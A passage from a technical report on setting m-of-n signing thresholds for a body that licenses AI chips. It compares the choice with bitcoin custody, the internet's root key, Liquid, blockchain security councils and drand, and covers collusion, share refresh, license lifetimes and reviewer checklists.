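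The body could also draw a new signing group every week, for example by picking seven keyholders from a pool of 21 and letting any four of the seven sign. An attacker who has bribed four members of a fixed group of seven can get a license every week, but one who has bribed four members of the pool can get a license only when all four are drawn, about once every 171 weeks. With five bribed members, at least four are drawn about once every 40 weeks.

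Rotation is a real improvement, but an attacker who needs only one license and can wait has a good chance of getting it. If all 21 keyholders were available every week, a fixed 10-of-21 rule would stop an attacker with five keys. Rotation works best when bribes are hard to keep secret for long. It also requires a way to cancel old keys, since former keyholders may have kept copies.

### Probability or worst case

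Kelkar and colleagues think designers can estimate the gain from collusion in some settings. For a cryptocurrency wallet, the gain is at most the money in the wallet. If only the customer knows the value, the customer could state the largest loss it wants protection against and pay for deposits to cover it. For a general signing service, they say the gain could be arbitrarily large, with no obvious way to limit it.

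A wrongful chip license might be worth anything from a week of cheap computing to a decisive lead in AI. Insurance does not solve the problem, because the victims would mostly be the public, and the customer who would state the loss may be one of the conspirators.

Some designers therefore set aside prices and probabilities and assume the worst about a fixed number of keyholders. If up to f keyholders may collude, either to sign or to refuse, then m must be at least f+1 and at most n−f. This requires n to be at least 2f+1, a condition Yakira and colleagues describe as the standard honest-majority assumption. With seven keyholders and three colluders, only 4-of-7 works. If the scheme must withstand four colluding signers but only two colluding refusers, it has to be 5-of-7.

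This method needs no probabilities, but choosing f still requires a judgment about how likely collusion is. A body that protects itself against three colluders but not four must think that four are much less likely. If it assumed that all seven might collude, no threshold would protect it.

Even a very rough estimate of the probability of collusion can be enough to choose a threshold. With p at 2 percent, q at 5 percent and a loss ratio of 100, suppose that four particular keyholders might also conspire to sign. The best threshold rises from 4-of-7 to 5-of-7 if they conspire more than about 0.003 percent of the time, or one week in 600 years. It stays at 5-of-7 until they conspire about 0.7 percent of the time, or one week in less than three years, so the body can choose 5-of-7 without knowing where in that 200-fold range the probability lies.

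A deeper problem with the estimate is that the chance of collusion depends on the threshold. At the prices assumed earlier, lowering m from five to four cuts the cost of a wrongful license from $200 million to $140 million, which would attract attackers who had been deterred by the higher price. The chance of collusion also rises with the value of computing, so a clean record from years when licenses were worth little is weak evidence about the future.

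A sensible compromise is to use the worst-case condition to rule out thresholds, then choose among the rest by expected loss. With nine keyholders and up to three colluders, m can be four, five or six. The formula for independent keyholders gives five at the same p, q and loss ratio. A 5-of-9 scheme would also withstand a fourth colluder.

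## Custody rules of thumb compared with the calculation

Organizations that guard keys with m-of-n rules seem to have chosen their numbers mostly by judgment, not from estimates of p and q. Bitcoin owners commonly use 2-of-3 or 3-of-5. Signing with the internet's root key takes three of seven officers, and recovering the key takes five of seven other volunteers. Liquid, the bitcoin network that lost most of its reserves in September 2026, pays out when 11 of 15 keyholders sign. Members of drand, a network that publishes random numbers for uses such as lotteries, must set a threshold of more than half. L2BEAT, which rates the security of blockchains built on top of Ethereum, wants at least 75 percent of a project's security council to agree before the council can override the project's software.

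Standards don't supply a number either. NIST's *Multi-Party Threshold Cryptography* project defines a threshold scheme as one that keeps a key secret while up to f of n parties are corrupt, and leaves the choice of f to the user.

The table uses L2BEAT's minimum of eight council members. For drand, it assumes that each of drand's 16 listed member organizations runs one node. Arbitrum is one of the best-known blockchains that L2BEAT rates.

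| Rule | Threshold | Compromises tolerated (m−1) | Absences tolerated (n−m) | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common bitcoin choice | 2-of-3 | 1 | 1 | Guard one owner's savings |
| Larger bitcoin choice | 3-of-5 | 2 | 2 | Guard one owner's savings |
| Root key, signing | 3-of-7 | 2 | 4 | Sign the internet's top-level keys on schedule |
| Root key, recovery | 5-of-7 | 4 | 2 | Rebuild the master key that protects backups |
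| drand, smallest allowed | 9-of-16 | 8 | 7 | Publish random numbers |
| Liquid | 11-of-15 | 10 | 4 | Release pooled bitcoin and approve blocks |
| L2BEAT's minimum | 6-of-8 | 5 | 2 | Override faulty software |
| Arbitrum's council | 9-of-12 | 8 | 3 | Override faulty software |

### The loss ratio behind each rule

For given values of p and q, each m-of-n rule is the best threshold over a range of loss ratios. Rearranging the formula for the best m gives the two ends of that range:

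Lowest ratio = ((1−q)/p)^(m−1) × (q/(1−p))^(n−m+1)

Highest ratio = ((1−q)/p)^m × (q/(1−p))^(n−m)

The table shows the range for the seven-member body's values and for the 10 percent failure rate that Buterin (2025) assumed for security council members in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*.

| Threshold | Loss ratio if p = 2% and q = 5% | Loss ratio if p = q = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 0.12 to 115 | 0.11 to 9 |
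| 3-of-5 | 0.30 to 279 | 0.11 to 9 |
| 3-of-7 | 0.0008 to 0.73 | 0.001 to 0.11 |
| 5-of-7 | 676 to 629,000 | 9 to 729 |
| 9-of-16 | 1,190 to 1.1 million | 1 to 81 |
| 6-of-8 | 32,000 to 30 million | 81 to 6,561 |
| 9-of-12 | 176 million to 163 billion | 6,561 to 531,000 |
| 11-of-15 | 20 billion to 19 trillion | 59,000 to 4.8 million |

The bitcoin rules fit ordinary assumptions. The rules at the bottom fit only if a wrongful action is far worse than a blocked one, or if keyholders do not fail independently. L2BEAT's 75 percent rule also implies a far higher ratio of wrongful-action harm to blocked-action harm at 9-of-12 than at 6-of-8.

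### Bitcoin custody

Unchained (2025), a company that helps clients store bitcoin, calls any rule with n = 2m−1 a "center quorum". The smallest are 2-of-3, 3-of-5 and 4-of-7. Unchained suggests these rules are popular because they protect equally against the two main threats, loss and theft.

The calculation supports this when the two threats are equally likely (p = q). A center quorum of any size is then best for loss ratios between q/(1−q) and (1−q)/q. When both probabilities are 5 percent, the range is 1/19 to 19. A bitcoin owner loses the same amount from a theft as from a lockout, so the loss ratio is 1, in the middle of the range.

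But btcguide warns that loss is far more common than theft on average, and this matters more as n grows. With p at 2 percent, q at 5 percent and a loss ratio of 1, center quorums are best up to seven keys, but 4-of-9 beats 5-of-9. With three keys and q at 5 percent, 2-of-3 remains best until theft is about 21 times rarer than loss, when 1-of-3 becomes best.

3-of-5 also does better than 2-of-3 in the calculation. At the same p and q, it cuts the chance of theft from 0.12 to 0.008 percent and the chance of a lockout from 0.73 to 0.12 percent. Unchained (2022) nevertheless recommended 2-of-3 for most people and businesses, because it believes complexity is usually a greater danger than thieves. Its clients typically hold two of the three keys, each with a signing device and a written backup, so they need four separate secure places. It says 3-of-5 would need six to eight, and that owners with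 that many items nearly always store some together or guard each one less well.

In the model's terms, Unchained claims that p and q rise with n. For 3-of-5 to be no better than 2-of-3, q would have to rise from 5 to 9.4 percent and p from 2 to 5 percent. Increases that large are believable for one person with eight hiding places, but less so for a licensing body, because a sixth or seventh keyholder is another institution with its own staff.

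btcguide's advice that no vendor's devices should make up a quorum protects only against theft. Under 4-of-5, it would allow three devices from one vendor, although a fault in two of them could lock the owner out. The dependency audit's cap covers both dangers and would allow only one.

### The internet's root key

At the seven-member body's p and q, the 3-of-7 signing rule is best only if a missed signing is worse than a misuse of the key. IANA does not appear to believe that, since its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) calls undetected misuse "completely unacceptable".

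One explanation is that everything needed to activate the key stays inside IANA's secure facilities, so a criminal who corrupts three officers still has to get into the building. If that lowers p to 0.1 percent, 3-of-7 is best for loss ratios from 0.28 to 5,400. Another explanation is that the officers are volunteers who have to travel, so q may be high. With p at 2 percent, q at 20 percent and a loss ratio of 100, 3-of-7 is also best.

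Recovery has a stricter rule because it is more dangerous and less urgent. Any five of seven shareholders can rebuild the master key that protects the backup copies, which they would need to do only if a site's working equipment had failed. The range for 5-of-7 includes the loss ratio of 10,000 assumed earlier for replacing a keyholder. IANA makes every shareholder prove once a year that they still have their share. It also requires written recovery procedures for the loss of two or more shares, and two is the most that a 5-of-7 scheme can lose and still work.

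IANA's officers and shareholders must come from separate organizations with no ties to those that run the root. But one operator owns the equipment, and the officers only unlock it. The US government considered an alternative, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, in which several operators would each hold a share of the key itself. Rival states would probably insist on something closer to that, because the current design would require them all to trust whoever ran the signing room.

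### Why Liquid can afford a high threshold

If keys fail independently, Liquid's 11-of-15 is the best threshold only if a wrongful payout is at least 20 billion times as harmful as a blocked one. Shared failures are a more plausible justification. In the common-shock model, if a single event has a 1 percent chance of giving an attacker eight of the 15 keys, 11-of-15 is the best threshold when a wrongful payout is 100 times as harmful as a blocked one.

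Liquid Network's *The Truth About Liquid* argued that thieves would have to compromise 11 separate devices around the world in person without being noticed, but the attackers of September 2026 did not compromise any. Blockstream's *How does the Liquid Federation's multisig work?* notes that payments would halt only if five keyholders stopped at once, and calls this very unlikely because the keyholders are companies spread around the world with a financial interest in keeping the network running.

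Liquid also has an emergency recovery process. According to Blockstream, every deposit carries a 28-day time lock, which the network keeps renewing while it runs. If the network stops, the oldest locks expire after seven days and the last after 28. Blockstream can then use its own backup keys to return the money to its owners. A lockout therefore delays access for weeks instead of losing the whole reserve, which makes a high m easier to justify.

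Someone who controlled Blockstream's backup keys could bypass the 11-signature requirement if five keyholders stopped working for a few weeks. Blockstream planned an update that would let the members reassign or disable those keys. A licensing body with a backup licensor would have the same weakness, because any group large enough to block a license could activate the backup by refusing to sign.

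### Security councils for blockchains

L2BEAT's rules apply to rollups, blockchains that process transactions separately and report the results to Ethereum. Software called a proof system checks those results, and a security council can step in if the software has a bug. L2BEAT's *Stages update* explains the 75 percent threshold as giving the proof system at least half the power. The arithmetic works if the proof system has half as many votes as the council. If the council has eight votes and the proof system has four, half of the total is six, so the council needs six of its eight members to win alone.

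Buterin tested the rule by calculating how often councils fail if each member has an independent 10 percent chance of being broken, meaning that the member signs wrong things and refuses to sign right ones. A 4-of-7 council with full control fails 0.27 percent of the time. A 6-of-8 council that shares power with the proof system fails if six or more members are broken, or if three or more are broken and the proof system also fails. His figures imply that sharing power is better once the proof system's chance of failure is below about 7 percent, and that removing the council's override is better only once that chance is below 0.0024 percent.

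He cautions that real members are not independent. The main safeguard is that at least three of the eight members, enough to block a decision, must come from outside the organization that runs the project. The other five can still be insiders, who need only one outsider to override the software. In the common-shock model, again with p at 2 percent, q at 5 percent and a loss ratio of 100, a 1 percent chance that an attacker controls all the insiders makes the expected loss at 6-of-8 eight times as high with five insiders as with four. The five could also block any decision, which matters less for a rollup because it keeps running without the council.

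A high threshold makes it harder for a council to act to prevent harm. L2BEAT describes how the foundation behind OP Mainnet, a large rollup, could have switched off the proof system, posted a false result and taken the money after seven days. Only the council could stop this, and it needed 10 of its 13 members to act, so bribing four to do nothing would have been enough to stop the council from acting, or just one if the threshold had been 13-of-13. In chip licensing, by contrast, a higher m makes an emergency stop easier.

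L2BEAT's current rule is that, bugs aside, blocking withdrawals indefinitely or forcing through a false one should require compromising at least 75 percent of the council. Some projects meet it by letting a small minority restart a stalled system. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* cites Starknet, where any three of 12 members can resume operations, so a permanent stoppage takes ten refusals. Such a low threshold is safe because the proof system rejects false results whoever submits them. L2BEAT doubts that the three could run the necessary machines in time, and has proposed that the guarantees should hold even if the whole council disappears. One commenter objected that this requirement belongs in a later, stricter stage.

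No software can prove that a license request is legitimate, but the licensing body could use a low threshold, such as 2-of-7, for licenses restricted to workloads it has already approved.

A lower threshold can also undermine a higher one when the same members hold both. Arbitrum had a 9-of-12 council that could act at once and a 7-of-12 council that could make upgrades after a delay, with the same 12 people on both. Nine members were supposed to be able to stop a bad upgrade during the delay, but if seven wanted it, only five were left to oppose it, so the real threshold was 7-of-12. Arbitrum DAO's *Constitutional AIP* (2024) raised the 7-of-12 threshold to 9-of-12. Similarly, a licensing body that lets four of seven keyholders propose a rule change that takes effect after a delay can't rely on five of the same seven to cancel it.

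### The two-thirds rule in distributed computing

Eleven is the smallest whole number above two-thirds of 15. Besides guarding money, Liquid's keyholders take turns proposing blocks of transactions, and 11 of the 15 must sign each block before the network accepts it, according to Blockstream's *What is a Liquid Network functionary?*. Their machines have to agree on one version of events, such as the order of payments, even though some of them may send false messages. A system that can do this is called Byzantine fault tolerant.

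Suppose up to f of n machines may lie or go silent, messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive, and a decision needs Q votes.

1. The honest machines must be able to decide without the others, because a silent machine may never answer. So Q can be at most n−f.
2. A liar can vote for one version in front of some machines and a different version in front of others. To keep both versions from winning, any two groups of Q voters must have an honest machine in common. Two such groups share at least 2Q−n machines, so 2Q−n must be at least f+1.
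3. Putting the largest possible Q, n−f, into the second condition gives n−2f ≥ f+1, or n ≥ 3f+1.

With n = 3f+1, a decision takes 2f+1 votes, just over two-thirds. Seven machines can therefore tolerate two liars, and need five votes.

Signing a chip license is easier because the keyholders don't have to choose between competing versions. A signature on a chip's random number is either valid or invalid, and a second license for the same number gives the owner nothing extra. The body needs only the n ≥ 2f+1 condition from the collusion analysis, so with seven keyholders it can tolerate three corrupt ones instead of two.

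drand uses this weaker condition. drand's *Security Model* explains that a node can send only one valid partial signature in each round, so lying to different listeners achieves nothing while the network is producing numbers. According to Davidson, in *Inside the Entropy*, independent operators in distant places make it extremely unlikely that an attacker controls enough nodes at once. An attacker who did could predict every future number but not change any of them.

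drand also warns of an attack that combines one corrupt node with several absences. In a 9-of-16 network, an attacker who controls one node and knocks seven others offline leaves nine, including its own. The other eight can't produce a number without it, so it sees each number first and decides when to release it. In the same way, a corrupt keyholder at 4-of-7 could demand payment for its signature whenever three others were away.

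The two-thirds rule does matter when the body chooses between conflicting decisions, such as two lists of new keyholders. Under 4-of-7, two groups of four may share only one member, and if that member signs both lists, both are valid. Under 5-of-7, any two groups share at least three members, so two dishonest keyholders cannot make both lists valid.

### Limits of the custody analogy

A bitcoin wallet can stay idle for months, so a key that is unavailable for a week does its owner little harm, but in weekly licensing it could block a license.

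The root key is a closer match because IANA signs on a schedule, but that schedule has much more slack. IANA must be able to hold a ceremony at 30 days' notice, and its signatures may expire up to 180 days in the future. During the pandemic, it added to its policy an emergency procedure for signing further ahead, in which it stores the extra signatures and releases them only as they come due. A licensing body that did this could still shut chips down by withholding the stored licenses, but whoever guarded them could release them early. Petrie's random numbers prevent signing in advance, because nobody can sign a number that a chip has not yet generated.

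Custody also has a single owner whose interests every keyholder is supposed to serve. Unchained points out that if an owner and hired agents divide the keys of a center quorum, exactly one side can always move the money without the other. The same is true of two rival blocs of states. If they divide the keys at 4-of-7, one bloc must hold at least four, so it could license its own chips and block the other's. If they split four keys evenly, each bloc has a veto at 3-of-4 and can license whatever it likes at 2-of-4. A body of seven could give three keys to each bloc and one to a neutral party, but the neutral party would decide every dispute between them and face most of the pressure.

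Some of Unchained's advice against collusion would not suit a body whose keyholders know who the others are. Unchained suggests that an owner can choose agents who don't know that the others exist, or mix companies with friends and relatives.

Finally, custody rules assume that the owner will replace a lost key. Unchained tells clients to do this immediately, by creating a new wallet and moving all the bitcoin to it. If a chip has its keyholders' public keys wired in permanently, the body can't replace a lost key. After one loss, a 2-of-3 rule would become 2-of-2 for the rest of the chip's life, and a second loss would disable the chip.

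## Rechecking m and n over time and under uncertain estimates

A keyholder notices that a key is lost at the next signing but may never notice that one has been copied. If chips keep the same public keys for life, copied keys accumulate, and a threshold that was high enough when licensing began may be too low a few years later.

### How compromise builds up

In the running example, p is 2 percent at any given moment. Suppose instead that hackers have a 2 percent chance of copying each key every year, and that the body never replaces a key. The chance that a key is still safe after five years is 0.98^5, or 90.4 percent, so the chance that hackers have a copy is 9.6 percent.

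| Years without replacement | Chance that hackers have a given key | Wrongful licenses per million at 4-of-7 | Wrongful licenses per million at 5-of-7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 5.3 | 0.065 |
| 3 | 5.9% | 362 | 13 |
| 5 | 9.6% | 2,348 | 146 |

After five years, the chance of a wrongful license at 4-of-7 is about 0.23 percent, or 440 times what it was after one year. It grows roughly with the fourth power of time because an attacker needs four copies. The table assumes that a single attacker gets all the stolen copies, which overstates the risk if different thieves hold them and don't trade.

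With q at 5 percent and a loss ratio of 100, 4-of-7 is the best threshold for only the first 20 months, until p passes 3.3 percent. After that, 5-of-7 is best for more than four years. Over the first five years, the average expected loss with 5-of-7 is about an eighth of that with 4-of-7. A body that has to fix m in hardware should therefore choose it based on the chips' whole working life.

Destroyed keys accumulate too. If each keyholder has a 1 percent chance per year of permanently losing its key, q rises from 5 to 9.7 percent in five years, and the chance of a blocked license at 5-of-7 rises from 0.4 to 2.3 percent.

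### Refreshing the shares

If the chips check one combined public key, the keyholders can replace their shares of the private key without changing the key itself. In *How to Share a Secret*, Shamir (1979) introduced the key-splitting method that makes this possible and pointed out that replacing the shares often would stop a thief from accumulating stolen ones.

A 2-of-3 scheme with small numbers shows how it works:

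1. The secret key is 5. The body draws the line 5 + 3x and gives the three keyholders its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. Any two of these points determine the line, and its height at x = 0 is the key.
2. To refresh the shares, the keyholders add a line that passes through zero, such as 2x. The new shares are 10, 15 and 20, and the height at x = 0 is still 5.
3. A thief who stole the first keyholder's old share (8) and later steals the second's new one (15) gets a line with a height of 1 at x = 0, which is the wrong key.

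Real schemes use very large numbers and a kind of arithmetic in which one share reveals nothing about the key. A 4-of-7 scheme uses a cubic curve instead of a line. Each keyholder contributes its own random curve through zero, so nobody knows the total change.

Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues turned this into a full protocol in *Proactive Secret Sharing* (1995). Their example is a secret that has to last five years. If its holders refresh their shares weekly, an attacker has one week instead of five years to compromise enough holders. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) describes a similar refresh for ML-DSA, a type of signature designed to resist quantum computers.

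Refresh also depends on keyholders erasing their old shares. An attacker who finds four forgotten backups from the same week can still rebuild the key. *Proactive Secret Sharing without Erasures* (Cojocaru, Kiayias and colleagues, 2026) notes that no scheme for ordinary computers can avoid this requirement, and proposes one that avoids it by using quantum computers.

The protocol can also repair lost shares, because the remaining holders can jointly rebuild a missing one without seeing it. This would stop destroyed keys from accumulating. Repair requires at least m remaining shares, so it would not have been possible in the cryptographers' 2025 election, where the trustee Moti Yung lost his key share under a 3-of-3 rule. A licensing body would need repairs often. If each keyholder is absent 5 percent of the time, at least one would miss the weekly refresh in 30 percent of weeks and be left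 with an outdated share. In *Pivot* (2026), a related protocol, the old shares stay in use until the new ones are ready.

Herzberg and colleagues assume that fewer than half the shareholders are corrupt at any one time, so that enough honest ones remain to use the key. With seven shareholders, this assumption covers 4-of-7 but not 5-of-7, where four corrupt shareholders would leave only three honest ones. A 5-of-7 body could still refresh its shares, but four corrupt shareholders could make the key unusable.

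### Why refresh does not help against a corrupted person

Refresh makes a stolen share useless only if the thief no longer has access. Herzberg and colleagues assume that someone detects an intruder and removes it, for example by rebooting the machine. Hackers who stay inside a keyholder's network for three months would get a new share every week. Refresh stops copied shares from accumulating, but it does not reduce the fraction of time that hackers are present.

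Refreshing the key shares does not stop a bribed official, who receives each new share legitimately and can misuse it right away. Suppose each keyholder has a 0.5 percent chance per year of falling under the control of a corrupt official, and nobody ever notices. After five years, about 2.5 percent of keyholders would be corrupt, and the chance of a wrongful license at 4-of-7 would be about 12 in a million. If officials served two-year terms and their successors started out honest, that chance would never exceed 0.34 in a million. Replacing officials therefore limits corruption much as refreshing shares limits hacking, but only if the outgoing official does not choose the successor.

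Refresh among the keyholders does not help when the chip stores seven separate public keys. Each keyholder could instead split its own key among several of its machines and refresh those shares, which would protect against hackers who break into the machines one at a time.

### How long a license should last

At 4-of-7, the 0.019 percent chance of a blocked license at each signing adds up to about 1 percent a year with weekly signing. With daily signing it would be nearly 7 percent, although each stoppage would probably be shorter.

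A longer license lifetime gives the body time to try again. Suppose chips still request a license every week, but each license lasts three weeks. A chip then stops only if three requests in a row fail. How much this helps depends on why keyholders are absent. The expert panel estimated q as 4 percent for outages, closures and misplaced keys, plus 1 percent for refusals that last for months. The table assumes the brief absences are independent from one attempt to the next, and the refusals continue through every attempt.

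| Attempts before the chip stops | Blocked licenses per million at 4-of-7 | Blocked licenses per million at 5-of-7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 194 | 3,757 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 139 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 48 |
| Unlimited | 0.3 | 34 |

The first retry removes most of the risk, and attempts after the third add little. The remaining risk comes from refusals, and a license would have to last many months to outlast them. Retries do just as little against lasting faults in shared software. After the September 2026 theft from the Liquid network, Blockstream reported that withdrawals remained suspended even after the signers had received updated software, because work to restore the reserve was continuing.

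With three-week licenses, a wrongful license lasts three weeks, and an emergency shutdown could take just as long. If the harm of a wrongful license triples, the loss ratio rises from 100 to 300. Even so, 5-of-7 with three-week licenses has about a tenth of the expected loss of 4-of-7 with one-week licenses, because retries prevent most of the blocked licenses that the higher threshold would otherwise cause.

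In Petrie's design, a license runs down with use instead of time, so a chip running at a quarter of its speed could stretch a three-week license to 12 weeks. A long lifetime doesn't help after a power failure, because a restart cancels the rest of the license. The body could keep a reserve of emergency signers for restarts, but it would have to count them as part of the threshold.

Some chips may also need longer license lifetimes to limit how much of a stored secret their licenses reveal. Petrie suggests adding backup security blocks that use no cryptography and instead compare the license with a stored list of 10,000 secret bits. Each license reveals 50 of these bits, so he proposes licensing such blocks monthly instead of daily. An attacker who recorded 100 licenses would know at most half of the list.

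### Thresholds that change over time

The threshold could also change on a schedule. Ray and Saraswathi first chose one fixed threshold for a bitcoin owner. They then let both the owner's and the attacker's chances of reaching the threshold decay over time, and found that the best threshold falls. In their example, a company's chief executive, finance chief and operations chief hold keys under a 2-of-3 rule. After a year without a transaction, the rule becomes 1-of-3, and after five years the chairman's key is enough.

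The owner losing keys over time does not by itself justify lowering the threshold. In their formula, the threshold depends on the ratio of two averages, which are equal if the attacker's chances stay constant. The threshold falls only because they assume the attacker also gets weaker. With their example values (a = 1, b = 2.5), if the owner's chances decay by 10 percent a year, the attacker's decay by 2 percent a year, and the threshold changes after five years, the best m/n falls from 0.75 to 0.58. For seven keyholders, that is roughly a change from 5-of-7 to 4-of-7.

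A licensing body should probably expect attackers to get stronger over time, since copied keys accumulate and hacking tools improve. Ray and Saraswathi also study this case. They conclude that the threshold should still fall if the attacker gains more slowly than the owner loses access, and rise otherwise. Their equations imply that it should rise in both cases. If the attacker's chances grow by 2 percent a year and the owner's still decay by 10 percent, the best fraction rises from 0.80 to 0.91. Their simulation covers only an attacker who gains faster than the owner loses, so it would not have revealed the discrepancy.

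### When an attacker can cause the delay

A falling threshold has another weakness, which the model omits because it assumes nobody can cause a delay on purpose. Suppose a 5-of-7 body switches to 3-of-7 after four weeks without a license. Three corrupt keyholders can block every license by refusing to sign for four weeks, then issue whatever licenses they like. If they are willing to wait, the rule is effectively 3-of-7 from the start, and the chance of a wrongful license is 264 in a million instead of 0.065 in a million.

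To prevent this, the lower threshold must be larger than the smallest group that can block a license, which is n−m+1 keyholders. A 5-of-7 rule could drop to 4-of-7, because the three keyholders who can cause the delay would still be one short. A 4-of-7 rule could not drop at all, because it already takes four keyholders to block it. Against an attacker with four keys, a 5-of-7 rule that can drop to 4-of-7 protects only as well as a 4-of-7 rule, although the stoppage would alert the other keyholders before any wrongful license appeared.

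Optimism, which runs the OP Mainnet blockchain, built a fallback like this for its security council. The original software removed signers who failed to show that they were still active, and gave sole control to a fallback owner if too few remained (Optimism, 2026). Optimism had said that its own foundation would take over when the number of signers dropped to seven. On a council of 13, an attacker who controlled the foundation's keys would have needed only to keep six members inactive for long enough, instead of obtaining the ten signatures the council normally required.

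Removing inactive signers one at a time is less drastic. Lewellen describes how Optimism's software could do this while keeping the required majority at 75 percent. But a smaller body is weaker even if the ratio of m to n stays the same. If the seven-member body lost two keyholders, its best threshold would fall to 3-of-5 and its expected loss would be about 12 times as high, so replacing absent keyholders is much better than removing them.

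Timers can also fail without an attacker. Liquid's emergency keys become usable only if the network fails to renew its time locks before they expire. Blockstream disclosed that two parts of the system had used inconsistent settings, so the network sometimes renewed them just too late. For 40 minutes, the emergency keys alone could have moved 870 bitcoin, although Blockstream said nobody had ever accessed those keys.

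In chip licensing, a falling threshold is therefore acceptable only for actions that aren't dangerous, such as running workloads the body has already approved. For licenses to train new models, a long stoppage is safer than a falling threshold, which would reward whoever caused the stoppage.

### Testing the estimates

The estimates of p, q and the loss ratio could each be wrong by a large factor, so the body needs to know which errors would change its decision. For example, p might be 4.3 percent instead of 2 percent. After ten years without a known compromise, the upper limit on the yearly rate is still roughly 4.3 percent, and p equals the yearly rate if each compromise lasts a year. With p at 4.3 percent, the formula for the best m gives 4.18 instead of 3.72, which changes the answer from 4-of-7 to 5-of-7.

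The table gives the best m for seven keyholders over a wider range. The highest value of p, 8 percent, is roughly what the expert panel's estimates would imply if break-ins became ten times as frequent.

| q | Loss ratio | p = 1% | p = 2% | p = 4.3% | p = 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 2% | 100 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2% | 1,000 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 5% | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
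| 5% | 100 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 10% | 10 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 10% | 100 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The best threshold is four or five in 33 of the 36 cases. If only one estimate changes from the running example, 4-of-7 remains best for p between 0.4 and 3.3 percent, q between 2.6 and 19 percent, or a loss ratio between 0.73 and 676. Between 10 and 70 absences in the first year's 364 signing attempts would leave the choice unchanged. The estimate p is the closest to a switching point and the hardest to check.

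To choose between four and five without settling on one value of p, the body can pick the threshold whose worst result is least bad. The table shows the expected loss at a loss ratio of 100 for the running example and three extreme cases:

| p | q | 4-of-7 | 5-of-7 | 6-of-7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 0.0007 | 0.0038 | 0.044 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.0028 | 0.026 | 0.150 |
| 8% | 2% | 0.118 | 0.0063 | 0.0080 |
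| 8% | 10% | 0.120 | 0.032 | 0.150 |

The highest expected loss for 5-of-7 is 0.032, compared with 0.120 for 4-of-7 and 0.150 for 6-of-7. Comparing each threshold with the best one in the same row also favors 5-of-7. Its expected loss is at most 0.023 above the best threshold's, while that of 4-of-7 can be 0.111 above. However, if the original estimates are right, choosing 5-of-7 gives the body about five times the expected loss it could have had.

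The expected loss rises with both p and q, so the worst case is always the one where both are highest. An exaggerated upper limit can therefore decide the result. If the body allowed for a p of 35 percent and a q of 10 percent, the formula would give 7-of-7. The range for each estimate should include only values that someone on the expert panel would defend.

### What a reviewer should check

A reviewer who receives a proposed m and n can test them in this order:

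1. Put the proposer's p, q and loss ratio for each action into the formula. If the proposer has no estimates, calculate the range of loss ratios for which the rule would be best, and ask whether they would defend it.
2. Find out whether p is a yearly rate or the chance at a given moment, and how long a copied key would keep working.
3. Look for the smallest set of people who could obtain a license by any route, including backup keys, rules for replacing keyholders, fallback thresholds and shared signing software. If that set is smaller than m, its size is the real threshold.
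4. Look for the smallest set of people or companies that could stop all licenses, and compare it with n−m+1.
5. Compare the license lifetime with the longest absence any keyholder has had, and ask how chips would restart after a power failure.
6. Ask for evidence that every keyholder still controls its key. Base's *Security Council*, a description of the council that oversees another Ethereum-based blockchain, requires members to sign a test message at regular intervals and to report a suspected loss or compromise immediately.
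7. Ask who replaces a keyholder that disappears, how long it takes, and whether the threshold changes in the meantime.
8. Move p and q to the ends of their plausible ranges. If the best m changes, ask why the proposer chose one side.

Several events should prompt the body to repeat the calculation before its next scheduled review:

| Event | Estimate to revise |
|---|---|
| A keyholder changes its owner, vendor, cloud host or legal home | Size of the largest group |
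| An attacker obtains a signature without stealing a key | Chance of a shared failure |
| A keyholder suspects a break-in | p, after refreshing or replacing the key |
| A new hacking tool or cryptographic attack appears | p for every keyholder at once |
| Absences fall outside the expected range | q |
| The value of licensed computing rises sharply | Loss ratio and the price of a bribe |

The Liquid thieves compromised no signing key (Narula, *liquid hack*, 2026), so a body that updated only p after such an attack would learn nothing from it. Recalculation is also too slow to stop an attack in progress. *Liquid Network* (Sawinyh, 2026) reports that the payment came less than 23 minutes after the request.

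A fixed expiry date makes a review harder to postpone indefinitely. ENS, a naming service for the Ethereum blockchain, has a 4-of-8 council whose only power is to cancel malicious proposals. Under the original rules, anyone could permanently disable that power from July 24, 2026, two years after the council began, so keeping it longer required a new decision. A licensing body should not copy this exactly, because chips would stop if the body's authority lapsed. It could instead keep the old threshold for routine renewals and suspend rule changes until the review is finished.
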